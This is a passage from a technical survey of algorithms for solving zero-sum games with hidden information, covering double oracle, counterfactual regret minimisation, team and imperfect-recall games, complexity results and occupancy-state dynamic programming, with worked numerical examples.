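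Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double-oracle method for matrix games in 2003. Applying it to complete plans in a game tree can take exponentially many rounds, so Bošanský and colleagues add sequences instead. A strategy for the restricted game may then not specify an action at private histories outside it, so each player has a default plan to follow there, such as "take the first legal action". The restricted game can also stop in the middle of play, when one player has a new sequence and the other has no allowed action to answer it. The method then gives the unfinished position a provisional payoff, calculated as if the player due to move followed its default plan and the opponent replied as well as possible.

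This provisional payoff must not be too favourable to the player due to move. If it is, the method's bounds on the value of the game can be wrong, or the method can detect a possible improvement without finding any sequence to add. With the right provisional payoffs, Bošanský and colleagues prove that the method ends after finitely many rounds with an exact equilibrium. The best replies along the way give upper and lower bounds on the value, so a user who stops early knows how large the remaining error can be. In the worst case, the restricted game grows until it includes every sequence.

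In a border-patrol game, an evader tries to cross a small graph while two patrol units search for it. On the version that was hardest for double oracle, the full sequence-form program took 352 seconds, and the fastest double-oracle variant took 21. The final restricted game contained only 692 of the patrol's 273,099 sequences. On another graph, with seven turns, the full program ran out of memory, and the fastest variant finished in under five seconds. Double oracle also solved a version of noughts and crosses in which players don't see each other's marks. The game tree has about a billion nodes, and solving it took almost five hours, or two hours when the default plan used sensible moves.

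Double oracle did less well on poker. Optimal play there mixes more sequences, about 5% of them in the larger instances, and solving the full linear program was often faster when it fitted in memory. Adding rounds of raising suited double oracle better than adding bet sizes. Bošanský and colleagues conjecture that deep, narrow trees suit the method because one best reply can add several useful moves at once, but they have no general criterion for which games it will speed up.

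### Regret minimisation

A different approach lets two simulated players play each other for many rounds and adjust their strategies after each one. The maximiser's average regret after $K$ rounds is the difference between the average payoff that its best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents and the average payoff it actually earned. Let $x^{(k)}$ and $y^{(k)}$ be the realisation weights in round $k$, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages over all rounds, and $f$ the expected payoff. The two players' average regrets are

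$$R_1=\max_x f(x,\bar y)-\frac1K\sum_k f(x^{(k)},y^{(k)}),\qquad R_2=\frac1K\sum_k f(x^{(k)},y^{(k)})-\min_y f(\bar x,y).$$

Adding them cancels the payoffs from actual play:

$$R_1+R_2=\max_x f(x,\bar y)-\min_y f(\bar x,y).$$

The right-hand side is the exploitability of $\bar x$ plus the exploitability of $\bar y$. So if both regrets shrink to zero, the average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if the strategies in individual rounds keep changing.

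This argument works only for averages of realisation weights, because it replaces the average of $f(x,y^{(k)})$ with $f(x,\bar y)$, and $f$ is linear in these weights. In terms of action probabilities, the correct average is the weighted one that reproduces a coin toss between two strategies, now taken over all rounds:

$$\bar\beta(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_k x^{(k)}(h)\,\beta^{(k)}(a\mid h)}{\sum_k x^{(k)}(h)},$$

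where $\beta^{(k)}(a\mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ at private history $h$ in round $k$, and $x^{(k)}(h)$ is the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way to $h$.

Measuring regret against every complete plan would bring back the exponential table. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues avoid this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) by splitting regret into one piece for each private history. Their method is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. It rests on the counterfactual value $c^{(k)}(h,a)$, the expected payoff from reaching $h$, taking action $a$ and then following the current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would allow play to reach $h$. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. (For the minimiser, the payoffs change sign.) The accumulated regret for action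 $a$ at $h$ is

$$r(h,a)=\sum_k\Big(c^{(k)}(h,a)-\sum_b\beta^{(k)}(b\mid h)\,c^{(k)}(h,b)\Big).$$

The player updates its strategy by regret matching. In the next round, it chooses each action at $h$ with probability proportional to that action's accumulated regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses uniformly. Each update uses only the numbers stored at one private history.

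To see why these local updates are enough, compare the current strategy with any alternative $x^*$ that has action probabilities $\beta^*$. Switching from one to the other at one private history after another, and adding up the gains, gives

$$f(x^*,y^{(k)})-f(x^{(k)},y^{(k)})=\sum_h x^*(h)\sum_a\beta^*(a\mid h)\Big(c^{(k)}(h,a)-\sum_b\beta^{(k)}(b\mid h)\,c^{(k)}(h,b)\Big).$$

Summing the bracket over all rounds gives $r(h,a)$. The weights $x^*(h)$ never exceed 1, so the total regret is at most the sum, over private histories, of the largest positive regret at each. Keeping every local regret small therefore keeps the regret for the whole game small.

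In the agreement example, the method starts both players with uniform choices. At the maximiser's first move, both numbers have counterfactual value 1/4, so neither has any regret. After a first 0, naming 0 again is worth 1/2 and switching is worth 0, so repeating has a regret of 1/4, and the same holds after a first 1. In the second round, the maximiser therefore picks the first number uniformly and repeats it, which is optimal. The minimiser has no regret and stays uniform, and neither player's strategy changes in later rounds. After $K$ rounds, the maximiser's average strategy guarantees $1/2-1/(4K)$, because it still includes the uniform strategy from the first round.

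CFR can also escape from "always name 0", where revising one stage at a time failed. If the opponent names 1, then naming 1 again after a first 1 has a counterfactual regret of 1 per round, even though the maximiser never names 1 first. Once the maximiser has learned to follow a first 1 with another, naming 1 first has positive regret too.

Most games converge more slowly than this one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret after $K$ rounds is at most

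$$\frac{\Delta\,N\sqrt m}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $N$ is the number of the player's private histories and $m$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

In one simplified poker game that Bošanský and colleagues tested, the full linear program took 278 seconds and the fastest double-oracle variant took 183. The game's value is about −0.1, and CFR still had an error of 0.12 after 400 seconds and 0.027 after an hour. The linear program or double oracle is clearly the better choice for solving a game exactly if it fits in memory. But CFR stores only a few numbers per private history, so it can handle much larger games. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a version of two-player limit Texas hold'em, simplified by grouping similar cards, that had $1.65\times10^{12}$ states, about a hundred times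 more than any game that earlier methods had solved. They sampled the cards in each round so that an update touched only 18,496 states, and completed two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors.

### CFR+ and first-order methods

CFR+ resets an accumulated regret to zero whenever it falls below zero. Suppose an action has built up a regret of −100 and then becomes the best choice by a margin of 1 per round. Ordinary regret matching does not play it for another hundred rounds, while CFR+ starts playing it in the next one. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn instead of simultaneously, and it weights round $k$ in the average in proportion to $k$, so that poor early rounds count for less.

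In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) used CFR+ to essentially solve the full two-player limit game, which has over $10^{14}$ information sets. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Compression reduced the storage needed for regrets and strategies from 262 tebibytes to 10.9. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind, one of the game's forced bets, per hand against the resulting strategy, so little that a human could not reliably tell it from an exact equilibrium over a lifetime of play.

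The proven convergence rate of CFR+ is still of order $1/\sqrt K$, so the bound doesn't explain its speed. The original proof also had a gap, because it relied on a link between regret and exploitability that holds when both players update simultaneously but can fail when they take turns. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2019) reproduces a counterexample by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the maximiser gets 1 if both pick 1 and 0 otherwise. Both players switch between 0 and 1 every round. The maximiser's regret is measured against the minimiser's current choice, which always matches its own, and the minimiser's regret against the maximiser's next choice, which never does. Neither has any regret, yet their average strategies play 0 and 1 with equal probability, and a best-responding maximiser gets 1/2 in a game worth 0.

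Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that a CFR or CFR+ update never lowers a player's payoff against the opponent strategy that player has just faced, which restores the original bound.

Brown and Sandholm (2018) took this further in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, with CFR variants that discount the regrets of early rounds, in some cases at different rates for positive and negative regrets. They describe the CFR family as the fastest way in practice to approximately solve large games with hidden information.

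First-order methods have better theoretical guarantees. They look for a saddle point of the bilinear function $\sum_{u,w}x_uA_{uw}y_w$ over the two sets of realisation weights. *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (2022) uses this formulation, in which each set of weights is a polytope called a treeplex. A basic version moves each player's weights a little along the gradient of that player's payoff, then returns them to the nearest point that satisfies the flow constraints. Optimistic versions also use the previous gradient to anticipate the opponent's next move. The excessive gap technique, which Yurii Nesterov developed for general optimisation problems, smooths the two players' best-response values and gradually removes the smoothing. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ over $K$ steps, so reducing the error to a tenth takes only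 ten times as many steps. Bošanský and colleagues nevertheless describe it as less robust than CFR and less common in practice.

### Growth with the horizon

The size of the game tree limits all these methods. With two actions and two observations per stage, the number of possible private histories for a player quadruples from one stage to the next. Over 25 stages they add up to about $3.8\times10^{14}$, more than the total for both players in limit hold'em, the largest poker game that CFR+ has solved. A POSG can reach this size even with simple rules and only two or three hidden states.

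Double oracle leaves most sequences out of its linear program, but it still has to search the full game for best replies. In the larger border-patrol games, this search took about three quarters of the running time. Sampling reduces the computation in each round of CFR, but not the number of private histories that need a strategy. Grouping similar histories does reduce that number, but the result is a solution to a different game. Zinkevich and colleagues could measure how exploitable their strategy was in the simplified poker game but not in the full one. Other poker programs re-solve parts of the game during play.

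Much of this growth is repetition. A POSG with three hidden states still has only three at stage 25, and many histories may leave the players in nearly the same position, but the game tree has a separate branch for each history.

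## Teams and forgetful players, for whom the change of variables fails

The sequence form depends on perfect recall. A player with imperfect recall forgets something it once knew or did, so several sequences of its own moves can lead to the same decision point. In the agreement example, this happens if the maximiser has forgotten its first number by the time it names the second. The same optimisation problem arises if two teammates who cannot communicate each name one of the maximiser's numbers, because a team is equivalent to a single player that forgets whatever the teammate now moving does not know, as Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) point out in *Team Belief DAG*.

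Programmers sometimes deliberately make a player forget, because merging private histories makes a game smaller. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on such simplified games. A POSG player is also forgetful if the solver lets it act only on its last few observations.

### One game, two values

Let $p$ be the probability that the first number is 1, and $q$ the probability that the second is 1. With perfect recall, the second probability could depend on the first number. Now it cannot, and the team guarantees

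$$\min\big(pq,\;(1-p)(1-q)\big).$$

The largest guarantee is 1/4. For a given product $pq$, the sum $p+q$ is smallest when $p=q$, so $(1-p)(1-q)=1-(p+q)+pq$ is largest there. The team therefore loses nothing by setting $p=q$, and its guarantee is then the smaller of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. Since the first rises with $p$ and the second falls, the guarantee is largest where they are equal, at $p=1/2$, and both are 1/4.

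The minimiser can hold the team to 1/2 but no lower. If the minimiser names 1 with probability $y$, teammates who know $y$ can both name 1 and get $y$, or both name 0 and get $1-y$. The larger of these is at least 1/2. If the minimiser chooses by tossing a fair coin, the team gets half the probability that its two numbers agree, which is at most 1/2.

The maximin value is therefore 1/4 and the minimax value 1/2. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) derives the same two values for three players who each turn over a penny. Teammates who know the minimiser's odds can agree on a number. If the minimiser knows their odds instead, they must randomise, and their separate coin tosses disagree half the time. The gap widens as the team grows. If ten teammates must all match the minimiser, they can guarantee at most 1/1024, while the minimax value is still 1/2.

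Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any family of strategies the players may use, a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when its maximin and minimax values are equal. The forgetful maximiser's game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In their example, a penalty shoot-out, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can guarantee herself no more than 0, and the goalkeeper cannot guarantee holding her below 1.

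### Why no other variables help

The realisation weights of a forgetful player still satisfy the flow equations, but they must also satisfy

$$x_{00}\,x_{11}=x_{01}\,x_{10},$$

because the odds at the second move have to be the same after a first 0 as after a first 1. "Always name 0" has $x_{00}=1$ and "always name 1" has $x_{11}=1$, and both meet this condition. Halfway between them, $x_{00}=x_{11}=1/2$ and the other two weights are zero, so the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The set of allowed weights is therefore not convex. It is a twisted sheet like the graph of the pennies payoff, since $x_{11}=pq$ while $p=x_{10}+x_{11}$ and $q=x_{01}+x_{11}$. A linear program that leaves out the extra condition picks the midpoint and returns 1/2, which the team cannot guarantee.

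No change of variables can remove the lack of concavity here. Relabelling the strategies changes neither the maximin nor the minimax value. If some relabelling produced compact convex strategy sets and a continuous concave-convex payoff, Sion's theorem would make the two values equal, but here they differ. The lack of concavity is therefore a property of the game, whereas with perfect recall it came from describing strategies by action probabilities.

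Counterfactual regret minimisation loses its guarantee too, because zero regret at every decision point no longer implies zero total regret. Starting from uniform choices in the forgetful agreement game, it finds no regret at any decision point and never changes its strategy. Yet against the minimiser's fair coin, always naming 1 would earn 1/2 per round instead of 1/4. The uniform strategy happens to be the maximin strategy in this game, but *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) gives a game in which strategies without local regret can be arbitrarily worse than the maximin value.

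### Team-maxmin equilibrium

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the standard solution for a team that faces one adversary and cannot coordinate its random choices. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the teammates randomise independently, with probabilities that maximise the team's guaranteed expected payoff. In the agreement example, each teammate tosses a fair coin, which guarantees the team 1/4. An equilibrium always exists in a finite game because the guaranteed payoff is a continuous function of the teammates' probabilities, which form a closed and bounded set. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends this existence result to certain infinite games.

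The name "team-maxmin equilibrium" makes sense if each teammate counts as a separate player. When all three players toss fair coins, none of them gains by deviating alone, although the two teammates would gain by deviating together. The three-player game also has equilibria that are worse for the team. If both teammates always name 1 and the adversary always names 0, the payoff is 0, and neither teammate can improve it alone. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that the team-maxmin equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. But Farina advises caution with the word "equilibrium", since the minimax theorem fails.

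### How hard the maximin problem is

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even if the opponent has perfect recall. A game built from a logic puzzle shows why. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three variables and a required value for each, and it holds if at least one of them has its required value. In the game, chance picks a clause and the player sets its three variables one at a time, knowing each time only which variable it is setting. The player gets 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The player can be sure of 1 only if a single assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Tewolde and colleagues note that the single-player problem remains NP-hard even with an allowed error of any constant below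 1/8.

Koller and Megiddo also found that optimal probabilities can be irrational even when every payoff is a whole number. Suppose agreement on 1 pays the team 2 instead of 1. The team still does best with $p=q$, and equating $2p^2$ with $(1-p)^2$ gives $p=\sqrt2-1$ and a guarantee of $6-4\sqrt2$, about 0.343. If a linear program with rational data has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, so its optimal value cannot be $6-4\sqrt2$.

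The problem is even harder if the opponent is also a team. Zhang and colleagues classify the problem by type of opponent and by whether teammates share a random signal that the opponent cannot see.

| | Against one player with perfect recall | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates randomise independently | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Teammates share a random signal | NP-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |

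The class $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains those whose proposed solutions it could check in polynomial time with the same subroutine. Complexity theorists believe that $\Delta_2^P$ is strictly larger than NP, and that $\Sigma_2^P$ is strictly larger than $\Delta_2^P$. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that the two results for opposing teams hold even without chance moves and with a constant number of players. The result for independent randomisation allows a small error because of the irrational numbers, while the result for a shared signal covers exact solutions.

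Under independent randomisation, finding exact answers belongs to a different family of complexity classes. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a result by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan that deciding whether a single forgetful player can reach a given payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is unsurprising because a construction by Tewolde and colleagues turns any polynomial into a game whose expected payoff is that polynomial.

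A-loss recall is a milder kind of forgetting, in which a player loses information only by forgetting its own actions, as in the agreement example. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that efficient algorithms exist for this case and look for ways to transform other games into it. A lone player with A-loss recall can follow a deterministic plan and infer its past actions from it. Against an opponent, the player may have to randomise, and then it can no longer infer its past actions from the plan. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) proves that computing a maximin strategy is still NP-hard in this setting.

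Finding any equilibrium of the three-player kind, however bad for the team, is a separate problem. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, report that with one adversary it is complete for CLS, a class of problems that local search on a continuous function can solve, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps. A related problem is to find a point in general min-max optimization where following the gradient would move neither side. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) described the complexity of this problem as "wide open". *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* reports that Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved it hard in 2026 for PPAD, the class for which computing Nash equilibria in general games is complete.

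### A shared random signal

Teammates can close the gap between the two values if they coordinate their randomness before play. Farina describes a team that writes joint plans, each covering every teammate, and seals them in envelopes. The team then draws one envelope at random, and everyone follows the plan inside. The teammates do not need to meet, because they can use a clock to seed identical random number generators. The team's optimal distribution over these plans, together with the opponent's best counter-strategy, is a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. In the agreement example, the team draws "both name 0" or "both name 1" with equal probability and guarantees 1/2.

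The payoff is linear in the probabilities of the team's joint plans and in the opponent's realisation weights, so the minimax theorem holds again and a linear program gives the solution. But the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. Farina shows that the payoff depends on the plans' probabilities only through the probability, for each leaf of the tree, that the drawn plan allows play to reach it. The possible values of these leaf probabilities form a convex polytope, so the program needs only a few variables. However, Zhang and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no set of constraints describing this polytope has a size polynomial in the number of leaves.

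Column generation avoids writing out the full program. Like double oracle, it adds in each round the joint plan that does best against the opponent's current strategy. In the agreement example, it needs only two of the four plans. Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard in general, because the logic-puzzle game is a special case. Zhang and colleagues describe column generation as effective in some small and medium-sized games, but with weak or no theoretical guarantees.

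Their own method replaces the team with a coordinator who sees only what is public within the team. At each step the coordinator issues a prescription, which tells every teammate about to move what to do given each piece of private information that teammate might hold. The coordinator also tracks which positions are still possible. Because the coordinator never forgets a prescription, flow constraints describe its strategies, and CFR works on them. In the agreement example the coordinator knows which number it told the first teammate to name, so its constraints are those of a maximiser with perfect recall.

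The size of the coordinator's problem depends on how much the teammates know privately. If a teammate holds one of ten cards and has two actions, the coordinator has $2^{10}=1024$ prescriptions for that teammate, and over a million for two such teammates moving together. Different courses of play can lead to the same set of possible positions, and a graph called the team belief DAG stores each set only once. Zhang and colleagues prove that this graph can be exponentially smaller than earlier representations and is never exponentially larger. In their experiments, CFR variants running on it beat the previous best methods on almost every game.

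An absent-minded player does not know whether it has already been at its current decision point. For such a player, a lottery over deterministic plans cannot always replace randomising separately at each visit. In an example that Tewolde and colleagues use, a driver gets 6 for passing two identical turnings and taking the third, and 0 otherwise. A driver who continues with probability $c$ at each turning has an expected payoff of $6c^2(1-c)$, which reaches 8/9 at $c=2/3$. The only deterministic plans are "always continue" and "always turn". Both earn 0, so any lottery over them also earns 0.

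### Dynamic programs for competing teams

If the teammates have no shared signal, the maximin and minimax values may differ, so a solver has to treat them separately. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2021) does this for two competing teams. The paper replaces each team with a coordinator who sees the information common to all players and chooses prescriptions with independent randomisation. It also lets both coordinators see all past prescriptions. A common-information belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state and everyone's private information, then contains everything the coordinators need to know.

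Two dynamic programs work backwards over these beliefs. At each stage, one takes the maximum over the maximiser's prescriptions of the minimum over the minimiser's, and the other reverses the order. The results satisfy

$$\text{maximin value}\;\le\;\text{max-min program}\;\le\;\text{min-max program}\;\le\;\text{minimax value}.$$

All four are equal if the original game has an equilibrium between the teams. Kartik and Nayyar (2019) had already proved such bounds for games between two single players in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*. Those games are guaranteed to have an equilibrium only if the players have perfect recall.

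In the agreement example, how tight the bounds are depends on when the minimiser moves, although nobody sees that move. Both bounds are exact if the minimiser names its number at the first stage. Both coordinators then know $p$ and $y$ at the second stage, and the second teammate can secure the larger of $py$ and $(1-p)(1-y)$. In the max-min program, the minimiser's best answer to $p$ is $y=1-p$, which leaves the team $p(1-p)$, and the team's best choice of $p$ gives 1/4. In the min-max program, both teammates name the number that $y$ makes likelier, and the minimiser can do no better than 1/2.

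If the minimiser instead names its number at the second stage, the coordinators again know $p$ by then. They face a matrix game with $p$ and $1-p$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its value is $p(1-p)$, so both programs return 1/4. The minimax value is 1/2, so the min-max program gives a correct but loose lower bound. The bound is loose because the minimiser's coordinator sees the first teammate's odds before committing to its own.

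Kartik and colleagues prove that if only the minimising team's prescriptions affect the belief, the min-max program is exact and yields an optimal strategy for that team. By symmetry, the same holds for the maximising team and the max-min program, so the max-min program gives the correct value of 1/4 when the minimiser moves second.

In their numerical example, one of two targets is vulnerable, and only one member of the defending team knows which. This player can signal to a teammate, who guards one target, but the attacker also sees the signals. If the attacker attacks both targets, the defenders lose 10 if they are guarding the vulnerable one and 20 if not. If the attacker attacks only the vulnerable target, they lose 15. If the attacker attacks only the other target, they lose nothing and the attacker becomes passive, with a 0.7 chance of staying passive at each later stage. Over 15 stages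 with a discount factor of 0.9, the computed minimax value is 65.2.

The attacker attacks a single target only when the belief that this target is vulnerable exceeds 0.72. When the belief is 0.5, the informed player signals a lot, because the attacker uses blanket attacks and a better-informed guard reduces the damage. Near 0.72 it signals almost nothing, since a small hint would trigger a targeted attack. The expected cost falls as the belief moves from 0.5 towards 0.72 and then rises again, so the value function is neither convex nor concave. Kartik and colleagues approximate this function with a neural network and search for prescriptions by gradient descent from several starting points. This search can miss the global optimum, so the figure of 65.2 is an estimate without an error bound.

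### Branch and bound for a forgetful player

Bošanský and colleagues compute maximin strategies with a guaranteed error for players who forget but are not absent-minded. They keep the sequence-form linear program and add a variable for each action probability at a forgetful decision point. Bilinear constraints then force the player to use the same probabilities whichever sequence led there. In the agreement example, the program is to maximise $v$ subject to the flow equations and

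$$v\le x_{00},\qquad v\le x_{11},\qquad x_{01}=x_0\,q,\qquad x_{11}=x_1\,q .$$

The two products are the only nonlinear part. The algorithm replaces each product with linear inequalities that enclose it, which gives a linear program whose value is an upper bound. The enclosure gets tighter as the range of $q$ narrows. For a lower bound, the algorithm converts the solution into a strategy that the forgetful player can use, then computes the opponent's best reply to it.

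Halving the range of $q$ tightens the relaxed program's upper bound. With $q$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the program gives an upper bound of 1/2, and repairing its solution gives $p=q=1/2$, which guarantees 1/4. If $q$ lies between 0 and 1/2, then $x_{11}\le x_1/2$ and $x_{00}\le x_0$, so the upper bound falls to 1/3, and by symmetry the other half has the same bound. Between 0 and 1/4 the bound is 1/5, less than the 1/4 already guaranteed, so the search can discard that range. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the bound is 3/10. Further halving brings the upper bound as close to 1/4 as desired.

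The actual algorithm represents each probability in decimal digits and adds digits where the error is largest. With $P$ digits after the decimal point for every such probability, the error is at most

$$10^{-P}\cdot d\cdot m\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2},$$

where $d$ is the largest number of forgetful decision points in any one play, $m$ is the largest number of actions at any of them, and $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs. For the agreement example this is $10^{-P}$, so two digits are enough for an error of 0.01. The number of linear programs to solve can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Each has polynomial size if the opponent has perfect or A-loss recall, but may be exponentially large otherwise.

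Bošanský and colleagues tested branch and bound on random games with six levels of moves. With three actions per move, it took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 158 for a general solver for programs with whole-number variables. With four actions, in games of about 5,000 states, the averages were 185 and 459 seconds. These averages exclude games that either method failed to finish within two hours. Branch and bound ran out of time on 17 of the three-action games and 30 of the four-action games.

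## The game of a single stage and why it has no payoff matrix

The sequence form handles all stages at once, in a linear program whose size grows with the game tree. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last stage. It computes the value of each situation once and reuses it whenever an earlier choice leads to the same situation. Richard Bellman introduced the principle behind it in the 1950s for a single decision-maker, and Lloyd Shapley extended it in 1953 to zero-sum games in which both players see the state.

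In Shapley's games, each state at each stage has its own payoff matrix. The entry for a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, which the solver has already computed by working backward from the last stage. A game with three states and 25 stages takes 75 small linear programs, no matter how many histories lead to each state. When states are hidden and histories are private, it is unclear what a solver should treat as the state. A workable substitute exists, but with it the game of a single stage generally has no payoff matrix.

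### What counts as a subproblem

Delage and colleagues set three requirements for a subproblem. Its description must be enough to predict the immediate reward and the next subproblem from the players' current decisions. Its solution must depend on the solutions of later subproblems, and those later solutions must yield a strategy that the players can follow.

Without an opponent, a player can work out from its private history how likely each hidden state is. This probability distribution is called a belief state, and many histories can share one. With an opponent, the belief also depends on the opponent's strategy, so the player's private history is not enough to determine it. In the pennies game, player 2's history before the guess is always the same and contains no information about $p$, the probability that player 1 hid heads.

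The two private histories together are enough to predict what can happen next, but neither player knows both. Suppose a solver treats "player 1 hid heads" and "player 1 hid tails" as separate subproblems. In the first, player 2's best guess is tails, and in the second it is heads, so player 1 gets −1 either way. The solver has then solved a game in which player 2 sees the coin. In the real game, player 2 must choose one guess, or one lottery over guesses, for both cases.

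The decision rules that both players have used so far are enough to determine the probability of every combination of hidden state and private histories. This distribution is called the occupancy state.

### The planner's view

Buffet and colleagues imagine a central planner who writes both players' strategies before the game, one stage at a time. The planner never learns which actions the players draw or what they observe, but knows every decision rule chosen so far and can therefore compute the occupancy state. Researchers first used such a planner for teams with a common payoff, where deterministic rules are enough, so the planner has finitely many options at each stage. When the players are opponents, the planner also has to consider randomised rules, which form a continuum.

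$T(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)$ denotes the occupancy state that follows $o$ when the players use the rules $\beta^1$ and $\beta^2$. It is the $o_{t+1}$ in the earlier proof that payoffs are linear in each decision rule. The update is deterministic even though play is random, because a random draw affects which history occurs but not how likely each history was beforehand. The planner therefore has a game without chance moves, in which positions are occupancy states and each side's move is a decision rule. Buffet and colleagues call this an occupancy Markov game.

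In the pennies game, the first occupancy state puts probability 1 on the initial state with both players' histories empty. If player 1 hides heads with probability $p$, the next occupancy state puts probability $p$ on "heads hidden" and $1-p$ on "tails hidden", each with the matching private histories, so $p$ alone determines it.

The occupancy state generalises simpler notions of state. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) notes that it represents an ordinary state if the players can observe everything, and becomes a belief state if all actions and observations are public. In *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016) use a slightly smaller version, a distribution over pairs of private histories alone, which loses no information because the probability of each hidden state follows from the two histories.

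By itself, the occupancy state barely compresses the past. It records the probability of each history, so one can work out the decision rules from it, except at histories that never occur. A solver saves work by merging histories that are equivalent for the rest of the game or by reusing results from similar occupancy states, and Delage and colleagues' program does both.

Merging can greatly reduce the number of histories to consider. Suppose the players repeat the pennies game, so that at each stage player 1 hides a new coin and player 2 guesses the previous one, without ever learning the results. By the tenth stage, each player has $2^9=512$ possible histories, or 262,144 pairs. Player 2 learns nothing about the current coin from its past guesses, and only the last side that player 1 hid still matters, so all these pairs reduce to one number, the probability that the last coin shows heads.

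### The payoff of a single stage

Let $V^*_t(o)$ be the value of the rest of the game from occupancy state $o$ at stage $t$. The single-stage game at $o$ asks each player only for a decision rule for stage $t$, and assumes optimal play afterwards. Its payoff is

$$Q^*_t(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)=r(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)+\gamma\,V^*_{t+1}\big(T(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)\big),$$

where $r(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)$ is the expected reward at stage $t$.

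Nothing follows the last stage, so the payoff there is just the expected reward, which is bilinear. Wiggers and colleagues identify this stage with a Bayesian game, in which each player receives private information and then acts once. A linear program over player 1's rule solves it:

$$\text{maximise }\sum_{h^2}v(h^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(h^2)\le\sum_{s,h^1,a^1}o(s,h^1,h^2)\,\beta^1(a^1\mid h^1)\,r(s,a^1,a^2)\ \text{ for every }h^2\text{ and }a^2,$$

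with $\beta^1(\cdot\mid h^1)$ a probability distribution for each $h^1$.

At the second stage of the two-stage pennies game, player 1 has nothing left to decide and player 2 has one relevant history and two guesses. The program has the same two constraints as the original matrix game, except that the occupancy state now fixes $p$. Hence

$$V^*_1(p)=\min(3p-1,\;1-2p).$$

The first stage has no reward, and player 2's action there has no effect. The payoff of the first stage is therefore $V^*_1(p)$, where player 1 now chooses $p$.

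### A matrix that gives −1 instead of 1/5

The entries of a payoff matrix for the first stage are the values of $Q^*_0$ at the pure decision rules. Player 1 has two such rules. If it always hides heads, then $p=1$ and the payoff is $\min(2,-1)=-1$. If it always hides tails, then $p=0$ and the payoff is $\min(-1,1)=-1$. Player 2's dummy action changes nothing, so every entry of the matrix is −1. Any lottery over the rows therefore also pays −1, so the linear program returns −1 and every $p$ is an optimal solution to it.

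The actual stage payoff rises from −1 at $p=0$ to 1/5 at $p=2/5$, then falls back to −1 at $p=1$. The maximum, 1/5, is the value of the whole game, and player 1's optimal strategy is $p=2/5$.

| $p$ | Player 2's best guess | Payoff if heads is hidden | Payoff if tails is hidden | Stage payoff | Matrix prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/5 | heads | 2 | −1 | −2/5 | −1 |
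| 2/5 | either | 2 or −1 | −1 or 1 | 1/5 | −1 |
| 1/2 | tails | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | tails | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The third and fourth columns show why no fixed matrix can work. A payoff matrix has one number per action, regardless of how likely the player is to take it. Here, an action's value depends on that probability, because player 2 adapts its guess to it. Hiding heads is worth 2 if player 1 does it less than two fifths of the time, and −1 if player 1 does it more often.

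Player 2's best reply is to the rule, since it never sees the action that player 1 draws from it. If $f(p,q)$ is the expected payoff when player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, then

$$\min_q\big[p\,f(1,q)+(1-p)\,f(0,q)\big]\;\ge\;p\,\min_q f(1,q)+(1-p)\,\min_q f(0,q).$$

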